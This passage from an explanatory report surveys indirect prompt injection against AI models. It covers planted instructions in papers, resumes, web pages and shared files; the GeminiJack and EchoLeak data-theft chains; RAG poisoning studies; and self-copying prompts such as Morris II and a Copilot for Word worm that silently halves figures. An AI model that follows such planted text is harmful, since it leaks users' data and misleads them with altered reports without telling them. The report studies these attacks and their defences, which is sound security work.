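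The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers, and Google Scholar showed no cases in published papers. Lin calls 18 a lower bound because the searches could find only familiar wording, and authors can add an instruction for reviewers and remove it before the paper becomes public. The count also has no denominator, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), published in September, still uses this count, which was then more than a year old.

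One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin answers that a real trap would use an instruction that does not benefit the author, such as a request to review a different paper. All 18 instructions favoured the author. Their nearly identical wording suggests to Lin that many authors copied it from one another, perhaps without much thought.

It is unknown whether any of the 18 gained from it. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own informal test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for criticism. Authors may not need planted instructions to raise their scores, since *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points.

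### Hidden text in resumes

The largest count of uploaded files comes from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, a recruiting software company that took part in the study. Some 83,277 came from a system that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' application-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

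Their main detector first used fixed rules to find text that a person would struggle to see because of its size, its colour or how little ink it left on the page. A language model then classified each hidden passage as either an attempt to manipulate screening or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 resumes, or 1.03%.

The true rate could be somewhat below 1% or well above it, although Zhang and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound. They estimated that 86.1% of the detector's flags were correct. If that held for both collections, about 1,750 of the flagged resumes contained deliberate manipulation, or 0.9% of all the resumes. To look for missed cases, they inspected 100 resumes that this detector and a second one had both passed, and found nothing hidden. That sample is too small to settle the matter, because even if 3% of the passed resumes had contained hidden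 text, there was about a 5% chance that the sample would include none of them.

Most of the hidden text contained no instruction. In 90.5% of the flagged resumes from the matching system and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems, it was material such as lists of skills or invented experience. Zhang and colleagues call this *data injection* and count it as a form of prompt injection. It is more like the supplier's false sentence than a command to an assistant. By these percentages, about 140 resumes, or roughly one in 1,400, contained an instruction.

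The practice is older than AI screening. Between 2019 and 2023, the detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of resumes in each half-year. Applicants in 2019 were presumably trying to fool keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they tested neither explanation.

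### Instructions on web pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about the subject, so two reviewers sorted the real instructions from the quoted ones, partly by labelling similar cases in groups. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

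They found another 3,312 cases through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. These cases came from searches for the phrases themselves, so they can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

About 70% of the 15,387 instructions were in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and metadata. Headers alone held just over half of the total. An assistant that receives only the text of a page never gets the headers, so these figures don't show how many of the instructions assistants read. Of the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements, the researchers found 2,703 concealed by styling and 236 visible. Most of the rest had gone from the page by the time they checked.

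Only 13 of the planted instructions were meant to extract secrets, such as the developer's rules or private data. About 8,900 were meant to disrupt the model, often by telling it to produce random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, about 3,100 to expose automated visitors, and 1,521 to promote a product, person or source. Some instructions fall into more than one category.

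Models usually ignored the instructions. The researchers chose 100 of them, gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for pages with their HTML markup, which may have helped the models recognise hidden material. Errors account for part of that difference, because about a fifth of the HTML trials failed, mostly when a page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model identified the planted instruction and still followed it.

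A summary is an easy test, and someone who wants random numbers has little reason to refine the wording, so these results are a poor guide to how a model would respond to a note written for a particular company. The search would also have missed unfamiliar wording, most languages other than English, and any page behind a login.

Google searched several Common Crawl archives for known phrases, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to check the results. It reported that malicious cases, those that try to steal data or destroy files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of cases in either month, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands. The comparison also covers only two dates, and the rate of planted instructions in resumes was falling during 2025, so the increase is a reason to repeat the search but does not establish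 a trend.

### Signs of organised attacks

Google found that most of the malicious pages looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors. It saw little use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Sewani was more alarmed, describing ten cases on live sites, including one that tried to make an AI agent send $5,000 through PayPal. He argued that shared wording across sites suggested "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation".

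Shared wording is weak evidence that the people planting instructions are working together. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 patterns accounted for 95% of their cases, but people can copy a well-known phrase from a blog post as easily as from a criminal toolkit. Some of Sewani's ten cases look more like jokes or protests against AI than organised attacks. One told the model to write a poem about corn, and another made it repeat the word "cows".

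Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered both reports in April 2026, noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. That judgement is now six months old, and Google's data ended in February. Some attacks on the web were more complex than the ones Google described. According to Khodayari and colleagues, *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, documents instructions that were obfuscated or generated dynamically. A single author could do either, so this is evidence of greater technical skill rather than coordination. Security researchers carried out the Rovo attacks of August 2026, so those attacks do not show that criminals have begun a campaign.

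### Harm inside companies

All these counts measure attempts, not how many employers interviewed someone because of hidden text or how many companies lost data because of instructions planted in a web page. The demonstrations against ChatGPT and Rovo are closer to office work, but in both cases the researchers controlled the attack and chose the conditions.

The counts also come from places researchers can search. Common Crawl cannot reach a company's wiki or procurement folder, and a company that finds a planted instruction there has little reason to announce it. Zhang and colleagues could study resumes only because a recruiting firm supplied them.

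Some attacks would leave little evidence. Stolen keys may show up in a server log, but if the finance analyst orders from an unapproved supplier, the order looks like ordinary carelessness. To trace it, someone would have to know which passages the assistant had read before it answered, and then notice the note in the unused column. The low rates on the public web are therefore a poor guide to how often this happens inside companies.

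## One stored document, many readers: persistence across teams

The supplier's note may fail the first time an assistant reads it and still work later, because the workbook stays in the shared folder, where assistants can keep reading it for people who have never dealt with the supplier. *Persistence* is a planted instruction's continued ability to affect later sessions and other users without further work by the attacker. An assistant can prolong it by copying the instruction into a new file or saving it in its own memory, but neither is necessary while the original file remains searchable.

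### Documents compared with software packages

A *supply-chain attack* compromises one component and, through it, everyone who relies on it. In software, the component is often a *package*, a bundle of code that programmers download instead of writing their own. If an attacker gets hostile code into a popular package, every program that includes the package may run that code, even though the programs' developers never dealt with the attacker.

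The supplier's workbook resembles a compromised software package in some ways. Procurement accepted the file from a company it was negotiating with, and the finance analyst later accepts it because it is in procurement's folder, without separately deciding whether to trust the supplier. The workbook also has many dependants, since the budget, the contract, the wiki page and the report template all draw on it.

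Cleaning up is harder with documents than with software packages. A package normally has a version number, and projects that use it often keep a file listing the exact versions they installed. When someone finds hostile code in one version, the download site can withdraw that version and each company can search its projects for it. SharePoint keeps earlier versions of a workbook, but a colleague who pastes three rows into a wiki page leaves no record linking the page to the sheet. A company that found the supplier's note could easily delete the workbook, but it would struggle to list the answers that had relied on it.

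Many packages also carry a cryptographic signature, which shows who published the file and whether anyone has altered it since. Office documents rarely have one, and it would not help much here because the supplier really did send the workbook, so the signature would be valid. Software signatures likewise cannot stop a trusted author from publishing hostile code.

The comparison with software packages overstates the danger of documents in one respect. A computer runs a package's code whenever a program calls it, but the supplier's note has no effect unless a search selects it and a model follows it, and either step can fail. The comparison is useful for identifying who is exposed, but not for estimating how often an attack succeeds.

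### Being found and being followed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) treats these two steps as formal conditions. It studies *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a model answers questions from retrieved passages. A planted passage meets the *retrieval condition* if the search ranks it among the *k* passages most similar to the question. It meets the *generation condition* if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when that passage is its context.

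The conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question will rank near the top of the results but contains nothing that would change the answer. Zou and colleagues therefore included the expected question in each passage so that the search would find it, and added about 30 words of false information that GPT-4 had written to support the wrong answer. In the main version of the attack, the attacker could not see the database or query either the search software or the model.

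The tests used three public question sets, with databases of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. For each set, the researchers took 100 questions with definite answers, such as who runs a certain company, and chose a wrong answer to each. They planted five passages per question, and the search returned five passages to the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. With seven other models, including GPT-4, it did so for between 88% and 98%.

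Simpler attacks show that retrieval and the content of the passage both matter. On the first question set, passages that only repeated the question always reached the model but produced the wrong answer in just 3% of cases. When the passages contained the false information without the question, the search returned about half of them and the attack succeeded in 69% of cases.

*PoisonedRAG* also tested passages that told the model outright what to answer, which is closer to the usual idea of a prompt injection. These succeeded in 62%, 93% and 71% of cases on the three datasets, while passages containing false information gave the paper's best results. The 62% and 71% figures partly reflect retrieval, because the search missed about a quarter of the instruction passages on those datasets. On the second dataset, where the search found nearly all of them, the instructions did almost as well as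 the false information.

These success rates are too high to apply to the supplier. The researchers planted five passages, which could fill all five places in the search results and leave the model no correct text to compare them with. When the search returned more passages than the researchers had planted, the attack succeeded less often. The supplier has only one workbook, and Copilot or a similar assistant would probably read the note alongside procurement's own records. The models in the tests are also several generations old.

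The attacker in Zou and colleagues' study also knew the question in advance, whereas the supplier has to guess what someone in finance will ask. The guess doesn't have to be exact, since the attack's success rate fell only to 87%, 93% and 79% when GPT-4 reworded each question in five ways. But rewordings of a known question are much easier to anticipate than everything a finance department might want to know.

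*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one passage for each target question instead of several. Its two variants outperformed existing attacks on several datasets. Planting a single passage is closer to the supplier's position, although the attacker still writes each passage for a particular question.

An attacker could instead try to make one passage match many questions. *RevPRAG* (2024), a paper on detecting poisoned answers from a model's internal activations, describes an earlier method that altered a passage token by token until it resembled a set of sample questions. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the search returned at least 97% of the passages made this way, but the attack succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time because the altered text was close to gibberish and gave the model nothing to repeat.

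### One employee's file in Copilot

Zou and colleagues attacked systems they had built themselves. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked a commercial product, Copilot for Microsoft 365, with the files stored in SharePoint. They assumed the attacker was an employee who could share a document but could not change the model or anyone else's files.

At a fictional clothing company, Alice, a regional manager, has written a report showing that jacket sales are rising. Eve, who works under her, shares a false report that they are falling. Bob, the sales director, asks Copilot how jackets are selling.

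When Eve planted only the false report, Copilot described both it and Alice's genuine report and linked to each, so Bob would probably have noticed the contradiction. Eve then added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others, and Copilot answered from her report alone. This worked whether the sentence was at the beginning, middle or end. When she added a second sentence asking for anonymity on privacy grounds, Copilot left out the link to her file. A third sentence, claiming that the content was confidential, made Copilot refuse to discuss the sales at all, even though Alice's report was still available.

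The failed attempt is the more informative result for the supplier, who would do better with an instruction like Eve's than with a plain false statement. If the assistant retrieves both the workbook and procurement's approval records, a false statement may only produce an answer that mentions the conflict. An instruction could hide the conflict by telling the assistant to ignore the records. Eve's sentence also worked on questions about the subject in general, whereas each passage in *PoisonedRAG* targeted one question.

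It is unclear how reliably the attack worked. RoyChowdhury and colleagues list several effective wordings for each effect, but they measured delay rather than success rate. The paper's sample answers also attach Eve's percentage falls to Alice's revenue figures, which suggests the answers are reconstructions rather than exact transcripts. Microsoft has had two years to change the product since then.

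To measure the delay, the researchers filled SharePoint with 100 to 500 ordinary documents on one topic and added 1% or 10% as many malicious ones. They then repeated a question until Copilot's answer changed. With one malicious file among 100 ordinary ones, the false report changed the answer after 74 seconds. The longest delay was just under 12 minutes, for the confidentiality claim with 50 malicious files among 500 ordinary ones. The change also took longer, about ten minutes, when the attacker had access to only half of the ordinary documents. An employee who shared a file before a meeting could therefore affect the answers people received during it.

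### After someone deletes the file

Copilot searches an index rather than the files themselves, so it can keep using deleted text until the index updates. In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' tests, Copilot continued to use a malicious file for about 42 seconds after they deleted it. When they deleted only the false text and kept the file, Copilot continued to use that text for about 74 seconds. Harmless material lasted longer, at 164 seconds for a deleted file and 183 seconds for deleted text.

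During that interval, Copilot still linked to the deleted file, but the link was dead. Bob would have seen an answer that appeared to have a proper source, but he couldn't have opened the file to find out who wrote it. The same delay could expose a confidential file that someone had shared by mistake and quickly withdrawn.

A delay of a minute or two is not a serious problem in the supplier case. It suggests that deletion works well once someone knows what to delete. A company that runs its own search system and refreshes the index every night could have a delay of perhaps a full day. Even then, most of the exposure would come from the months before anyone noticed the note, and deleting the workbook would not correct a budget that the analyst had already written.

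### GeminiJack

In December 2025 the security company Noma Security published an attack on Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. Noma called it GeminiJack. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, reproduces the company's description, which has four steps:

1. The attacker shares a normal-looking Google document with someone in the target company. A calendar invitation or an email would also do. Instructions inside it tell the assistant to search for sensitive terms, such as "acquisition", and to put the results in the web address of an image on the attacker's server.

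2. An employee later asks Gemini Enterprise for something routine, such as the budget plans for the fourth quarter.

3. The search retrieves the attacker's document because it appears relevant. Gemini treats the planted instructions as part of the request and searches the email, calendars and documents that it has permission to read.

4. Gemini includes the image in its answer. The employee's browser tries to load it, and in doing so sends the search results to the attacker.

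GeminiJack's leak through an image address resembles Zenity's attack on ChatGPT. Zenity's victim chose the poisoned document and asked for a summary of it, but a GeminiJack victim did not need to know that the document existed. According to Noma's account in SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, an attacker could share a document about budgets without triggering a notification, then wait for any employee to search for budgets. The employee would still receive the information they had asked for, so they would have little reason to suspect anything.

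Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described the flaw accurately. Noma's evidence was a video of one successful theft, which shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have succeeded. Paganini writes that a single injection could have taken years of email and entire document collections. That would have required many searches, because Gemini had to write the stolen text into its answer, and each answer could hold only a limited amount. But a document that stayed in the company's files might have come up in many searches.

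Most accounts date Noma's report of the flaw to June 2025, but SecurityWeek dates it to May, possibly because Noma wrote the date as 05/06/25. The two companies had resolved the flaw by November, so the attack may have worked for about five months after Google first heard of it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related product for building search tools, work with their retrieval and indexing systems. Google also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same model-based workflows. Noma's blog post claimed that the fix dealt with the underlying confusion between instructions and content. But Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know what Google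 had modified (SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*), so the public evidence shows only that Google closed this attack route.

EchoLeak, an attack with the same pattern, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot earlier in 2025. SC Media credits the security company Aim Security with discovering it. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, the attack began with one email from outside the company, which the recipient did not have to open. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, the search could retrieve the email and its hidden instruction, and Copilot could then leak internal information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there are no known cases of mass theft. An email usually reaches fewer people's assistants than a file in a shared folder, so one copy has fewer chances to work.

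### Estimating the exposure

A rough calculation can show how much those extra chances matter. Suppose employees ask their assistants *n* questions in some period. Let *r* be the probability that a question retrieves the supplier's note, and *f* the probability that the model follows the note once it has retrieved it. A *compromise* here means one answer in which the model follows the note. If the questions are independent:

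```
expected compromises    =  n × r × f
chance of at least one  =  1 − (1 − r × f)^n
```

In the second line, `1 − r × f` is the chance that one question passes without a compromise. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* questions do.

At 1,000 questions a month, with *r* at 5% and *f* at 1%, the note reaches the model about 50 times a month. The expected number of compromises is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is about 39%. Over twelve months, with no further work by the supplier, the expected number rises to 6 and the chance to over 99%.

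These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. In the next table, the number of questions stays at 12,000 a year and the other two values change.

| Retrieval probability (*r*) | Follow probability (*f*) | Expected compromises in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 6 | over 99% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.06 | 6% |

A company could estimate *r* from its search logs by counting how many questions retrieved the workbook. To estimate *f*, it would have to test its own model on the actual note. The 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured on web pages suggests only that 1% is not unreasonable.

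Because the formulas multiply *r* by *f*, cutting either one tenfold has the same effect. A company can't easily retrain the model it rents, but it can usually decide which files the assistant searches. Keeping suppliers' files out of the general index and providing them only on request might reduce *r* considerably. The drawback is that the finance analyst would have to know where to look to get prices from the workbook.

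### Why the questions are not independent

The formula for the probability of at least one compromise assumes that each question is an independent draw, which is unrealistic. Searching the same index with the same question normally returns the same passages. Two analysts who ask for the list of approved suppliers will probably both retrieve the note or both miss it. A model given identical contexts will often produce similar answers. Zou and colleagues found that their attack remained effective when they raised the setting that makes a model's output more random. This suggests that success depended mainly on the question and the passages, not on randomness in generating the answer.

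In an extreme case, all 50 monthly retrievals could come from one automated budget report that sends the same question to the same model. Suppose the note has a 1% chance of working on that question and, if it works, does so every time. The expected number of compromises is still 1% of 50, or 0.5 a month, but the chance of at least one is 1% instead of 39%. If the note works, the company gets 50 false answers in the first month.

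Over a year, the vendor updates the model, employees ask new questions, and new files alter which passages appear beside the note. Any of these changes could let a note that failed before succeed. The annual chance of at least one compromise would therefore probably lie between the 1% of this extreme case and the 99% of the independent one. That range is too wide for a useful forecast, but the expected number of compromises is the same in both cases. Correlation makes a company more likely to avoid compromise entirely, but increases the damage if it does not.

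### A hidden line in a midterm

A university assignment in 2026 exposed many readers to the same planted line. Jason Gibson, who teaches history at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, asked students in an online midterm to compare the Industrial Revolution with the modern digital age. In the question, he hid an instruction to include a nonsensical mention of Madagascar, using white text on a white background. Students who copied the question into a chatbot copied the hidden line with it.

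Thirty-two of the 35 students across two classes submitted answers that mentioned Madagascar. One wrote that it "wore a toaster to a basketball game" (IBTimes UK's *Professor Goes Viral After Hidden AI Trap Exposes 32 ChatGPT Cheaters*). Gibson first reported this in a TikTok video on 20 July (SuperTalk's *Alcorn State professor uses hidden method to catch 32 students using AI*), and local television and national outlets then covered the story. The figures come from Gibson, and nobody has independently checked them against the students' files (Dagens' *Professor’s secret AI trap catches 32 students*).

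Nobody knows how many of the 35 students used a chatbot, so the result can't be read as a 91% attack success rate. All 35 might have used one, with three of them noticing the odd sentence and deleting it. Nobody knows which chatbots they used, either. If most pasted the same question into the same one, the 32 answers are closer to one test repeated many times than to 32 separate tests.

At least one student may have seen the line. Black Enterprise's *Alcorn State University Professor Catches 32 Students Using AI Chatbots On Midterm* (2026) reports that Gibson adjusted one student's score after the student explained that she used dark mode. The article says this setting kept the hidden text off her screen, which is puzzling because dark mode normally makes white text easier to see. A student who could read the line might have followed it without using AI.

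The chatbots also had more reason to follow the line than an assistant reading the supplier's workbook would have. The students had pasted it into their own requests, among genuine instructions for the assignment, so it appeared to come from the user. When a search retrieves the workbook, the note arrives as part of a file, and a well-designed assistant can at least keep track of whether text came from a file or from the user.

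Gibson said the students had obviously not reread their answers. Anyone who reread them would notice the sentences his hidden line produced, but the supplier wants a sentence that looks normal in a budget.

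## How assistants copy planted instructions into new documents

So far, the supplier's note has reached new files only when an employee copied it. An assistant could copy it too, if the note also told the assistant to include the note in everything it wrote. The finance analyst's draft budget would then contain the note and could spread it further, even after somebody deleted the workbook.

Some planted instructions merely persist, while others can be copied into a new document each time an assistant uses one that already contains them. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) makes a similar distinction between injections that alter an assistant's behaviour across later sessions and *AI worms*, which spread from one system to another.

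### Morris II

The best-known early experiments used email. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, named their attack Morris II after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. They defined a self-replicating prompt as text *x* that makes a model *G* write *x* again, along with whatever else the attacker wants:

```
G(w + x + y)  →  payload + x
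```

Here *w* and *y* are the ordinary text around the planted passage *x*, and the payload is the harmful output, such as a list of private phone numbers. Because the output contains *x*, it can have the same effect on the next model that reads it.

The target was an email assistant that the researchers had built, which wrote replies with the help of stored emails. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker emails a user, whose assistant stores the message.

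2. Someone else writes to that user. The assistant searches its store for related emails and retrieves the attacker's message among them.

3. The model writes a reply containing private details from the retrieved emails and a copy of the planted text.

4. The other person's assistant stores the reply, and can now pass the text on to that person's correspondents.

For test data, the researchers took 50 emails from one author's academic account, 25 sent and 25 received. They removed one received email at a time, added the planted email to the rest, and had the assistant reply to the one they had removed. They repeated this with between 5 and 50 emails in the context, and counted a copy only if it matched the planted text exactly. The results for Gemini Pro, a Google model of the time, were:

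| Emails in the context | Chance of retrieving the planted email | Chance of copying it and leaking data | Resulting spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10 to 20 emails |
| 20 to 30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2 to 5 emails |
| 35 to 50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 emails |

With a larger context, the assistant was more likely to retrieve the planted text but copied it less reliably, so the attack spread fastest with mid-sized contexts. GPT-4 copied the text every time when the context held 5 or 10 emails. Its results for the largest contexts are unclear because the paper gives two conflicting ranges, 30–50% and 0–30%.

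A second version hid the instruction in an image attached to an advertisement. LLaVA, an open model that can read images, classified the original email as spam but the altered one as worth forwarding. The email software then forwarded the same image, so the model did not have to reproduce the instruction. The attacker needed a copy of the model to make the image.

In a January 2025 revision, Cohen and colleagues used the public Enron email collection and reported that the attack compromised one new assistant for every five emails the model generated. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a conference version of the work, reports that each compromised client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. At one in five, reaching 20 new clients would take about 100 generated emails per compromised client, so the speed depends on people letting assistants write a lot of email.

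The revision also reports a test of a defence that looks for similarities between a model's input and its output, since a self-copying prompt has to appear in both. The defence caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages. It would probably be harder to use on office reports, which often repeat paragraphs and tables from their sources for good reason.

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the Morris II attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked. *AgentWorm* (2026) fairly criticises Morris II for being tested on simplified assistants. It also claims that such attacks make only one hop and stop once the retrieved material changes. That is too harsh, because Morris II kept its text in each assistant's store, and the revised paper measured its performance over several hops. *Autonomous LLM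 Agent Worms* (2026) presented an attack closer to one through shared documents, which spread between existing agent systems through the files they save.

Cohen and colleagues avoided commercial products for fear of releasing a worm, so their results left open whether an ordinary office assistant would copy planted text into a finished document.

### The Copilot for Word disclosure

On 28 July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published a demonstration in Microsoft 365 Copilot for Word. His poisoned document was a market analysis containing instructions in white, eight-point text. Word strips this formatting before it sends a document to the model.

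According to The Hacker News, Copilot used the market analysis as a source for a first-quarter report and halved every financial figure. It also copied the full instructions into the report, again in white, eight-point text, and did not tell the user about either change. Halving every amount leaves totals and percentages consistent, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

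Måløy then started a second session with only the finished report attached, not the market analysis. Copilot still halved the figures in a second-quarter draft and added the instructions to that draft. The instructions now came from an internal report that Copilot had written for the victim.

The victim did not have to choose the poisoned file. In Måløy's test, Copilot searched OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file storage, and found the poisoned market analysis outside the folder that held the other sources. Work IQ, the software that selects material for Copilot, still had to rate the file as relevant. Word can base one draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings, and few users are likely to read them all first. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reported that the attacker needed only a way to share a document, not access to the victim's account.

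Each new copy requires a user to ask Copilot to draft or edit something while a document containing the instructions is in its context. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* notes that Måløy did not show the instructions taking effect when someone only opened or shared a file. He reported no use by attackers and withheld his exact wording. The Hacker News gives no figure for how often Copilot copied the instructions, so the demonstration shows that they can spread between documents but not how far they would spread in a company.

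Måløy calls the attack one of the first public demonstrations of an AI worm in a mainstream office suite. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, also uses the term, and writes that he had often seen white-on-white text but never an example designed to copy itself. A worm usually spreads between machines without users' help. Måløy's attack is closer to a computer virus, because it is stored in a document and spreads only when someone uses that document.

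### Two mitigations in 144 days

Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days before publishing, instead of the usual 90. The dates below come from The Hacker News and iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| Early April | Microsoft releases a new version of Edit with Copilot, and Måløy's original wording stops working |
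| Between April and July | Måløy reports that different wording works, and Microsoft opens a second case the next day |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the model behind Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy gets the full chain to work on GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | The attack still works, and Måløy publishes |

The first mitigation addressed only one wording, so it is not surprising that another got through. The second, a model upgrade, also failed. Måløy's attack still worked on 15 July with a newer model than the one Microsoft had just installed, which suggests that general upgrades will not reliably solve the problem. He attributes this to the fact that a model must read hostile text before it can judge it.

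Microsoft replied that its defences block malicious instructions "at multiple points", and advised customers to be cautious with unfamiliar content and review what Copilot produces. Its classifiers for this kind of attack may not be available in every Copilot feature, and neither Microsoft nor Måløy has said whether the classifiers detect his wording. The Hacker News found no Microsoft advisory for the flaw and no entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

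Coverage after the disclosure, including *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 1 August 2026), retells Måløy's findings, so the evidence still rests largely on his own tests and on Microsoft's confirmation, as reported in his timeline. The Next Web reports that Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, so the flaw could matter even if the copying rarely succeeds.

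### When carriers multiply

Whether planted text spreads or dies out depends on how many new carriers each existing one produces. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease its reproduction number, *R*. For documents it can be written as:

```
R = drafts made from one carrier × chance that each draft copies the instruction
```

Suppose employees make four drafts from each carrier over its lifetime, and each draft has a 30% chance of copying the instruction. *R* is then 4 × 0.3, or 1.2, so the expected number of carriers grows from one to 1.2 in the next generation, 1.44 in the one after, and about 6 in the tenth. If the chance of copying is 15%, *R* is 0.6 and the chain dies out after an expected total of 2.5 carriers, including the original.

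These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has published measurements of either one for office documents. Even with an *R* of 1.2, the chain can die out. There is a 24% chance that none of the first four drafts copies the instruction, and if every draft is independent, about a 60% chance that the chain eventually ends. The average is still above 1 because the remaining chains can grow very large.

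When *R* is close to 1, a small change can determine whether planted instructions keep spreading. If employees made three drafts from each carrier instead of four, an *R* of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Gridinsoft recommends checking assistant-written documents before anyone uses them as sources, which would reduce the number of drafts made from carriers.

A single average can be misleading when some files produce many more drafts than others. Suppose each infected template leads to eight infected reports, and each of those reports has a 20% chance of becoming the basis for another infected template. Each infected template then leads to an average of 1.6 new infected templates, even though infection never passes directly between two reports or two templates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a more formal example with two classes of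 agent, also using invented inputs. Neither class could sustain the spread alone, but infection passing between them raises the overall growth factor to 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside material and limiting what they store reduces it to 0.381.

A planted instruction can cause serious harm even when *R* is well below 1. With a 15% chance of copying, most drafts would not carry the instruction, but all four could still contain halved figures.

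### The macro viruses of the 1990s

Word documents have carried self-copying code before. In 1995 a virus called Concept spread through *macros*, small programs stored inside a document. When a user opened an infected file, the macro copied itself into Normal.dot, the template that Word loads when it starts. It then copied itself into other documents as the user saved them. In 1999 the Melissa virus also emailed an infected document to the first 50 entries in the user's Outlook address book.

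Antivirus scanners helped contain these viruses, but changes to Word's defaults had a more lasting effect. Word 97 displayed a warning when a document contained macros, and many people clicked through it. Word 2000 disabled macros by default unless a trusted publisher had signed them, and from 2007 the standard Word file format could not hold macros. Criminals returned to macros in the 2010s, persuading users to enable them and mostly using them to install other malware. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet.

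Like Concept, Måløy's attack travels in files that colleagues have good reason to exchange, depends on routine actions by users, and can turn a template into a source of new infections. It is less dependable than Concept was, because a model may ignore a planted instruction or copy it incompletely.

The remedy for malicious macros is harder to apply to Copilot. Microsoft could switch macros off with little disruption because most people who open a document do not need them. But Copilot has to read the sentences in a market analysis to draft from it, and there is no separate component to switch off that handles only the planted ones. Keeping outside files out of Copilot's general search would reduce the number of drafts made from the original poisoned document, but the search would still include an infected report created inside the company.

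### Memory as a second store

Planted text can also survive outside documents. Copilot, ChatGPT and other assistants save *memories*, which are facts or preferences they carry into later conversations. If the supplier's note caused the finance analyst's assistant to save a memory that the supplier was approved, the false claim could appear in later drafts even when no search retrieved the workbook.

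In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose by 31 companies. A typical prompt told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and clicking one opened the assistant with the prompt already entered. All 31 companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools had made such links easy to create.

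Microsoft does not give the share of these attempts that succeeded, but it notes that results varied between assistants and over time. As in the link attack on Rovo, the prompts arrived as the user's own requests, not in a poisoned document.

Material an assistant reads can also plant memories that persist into later sessions. In June, Måløy disclosed that a malicious web page could make Copilot's summary feature save an unwanted memory. According to iTnews, the memory persisted across the victim's web and work sessions until someone deleted it, and Microsoft has since fixed the flaw for all customers. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, as summarised by daily.dev, describes a separate attack in which an attacker used planted text to write false memories into Microsoft 365 Copilot, then used those memories to leak data from later conversations. Microsoft patched that flaw in early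 2026.

A memory usually belongs to one user, so it does not multiply the way an infected template can. But if the assistant writes a false claim from memory into a shared report, the claim can spread to other documents. Copilot users can view their saved memories, delete individual ones or turn the feature off, but those who do not suspect a problem have no reason to look.

### Cleaning up

Deleting the original file is only the beginning. If the supplier's note could copy itself, the company would have to look for at least five things:

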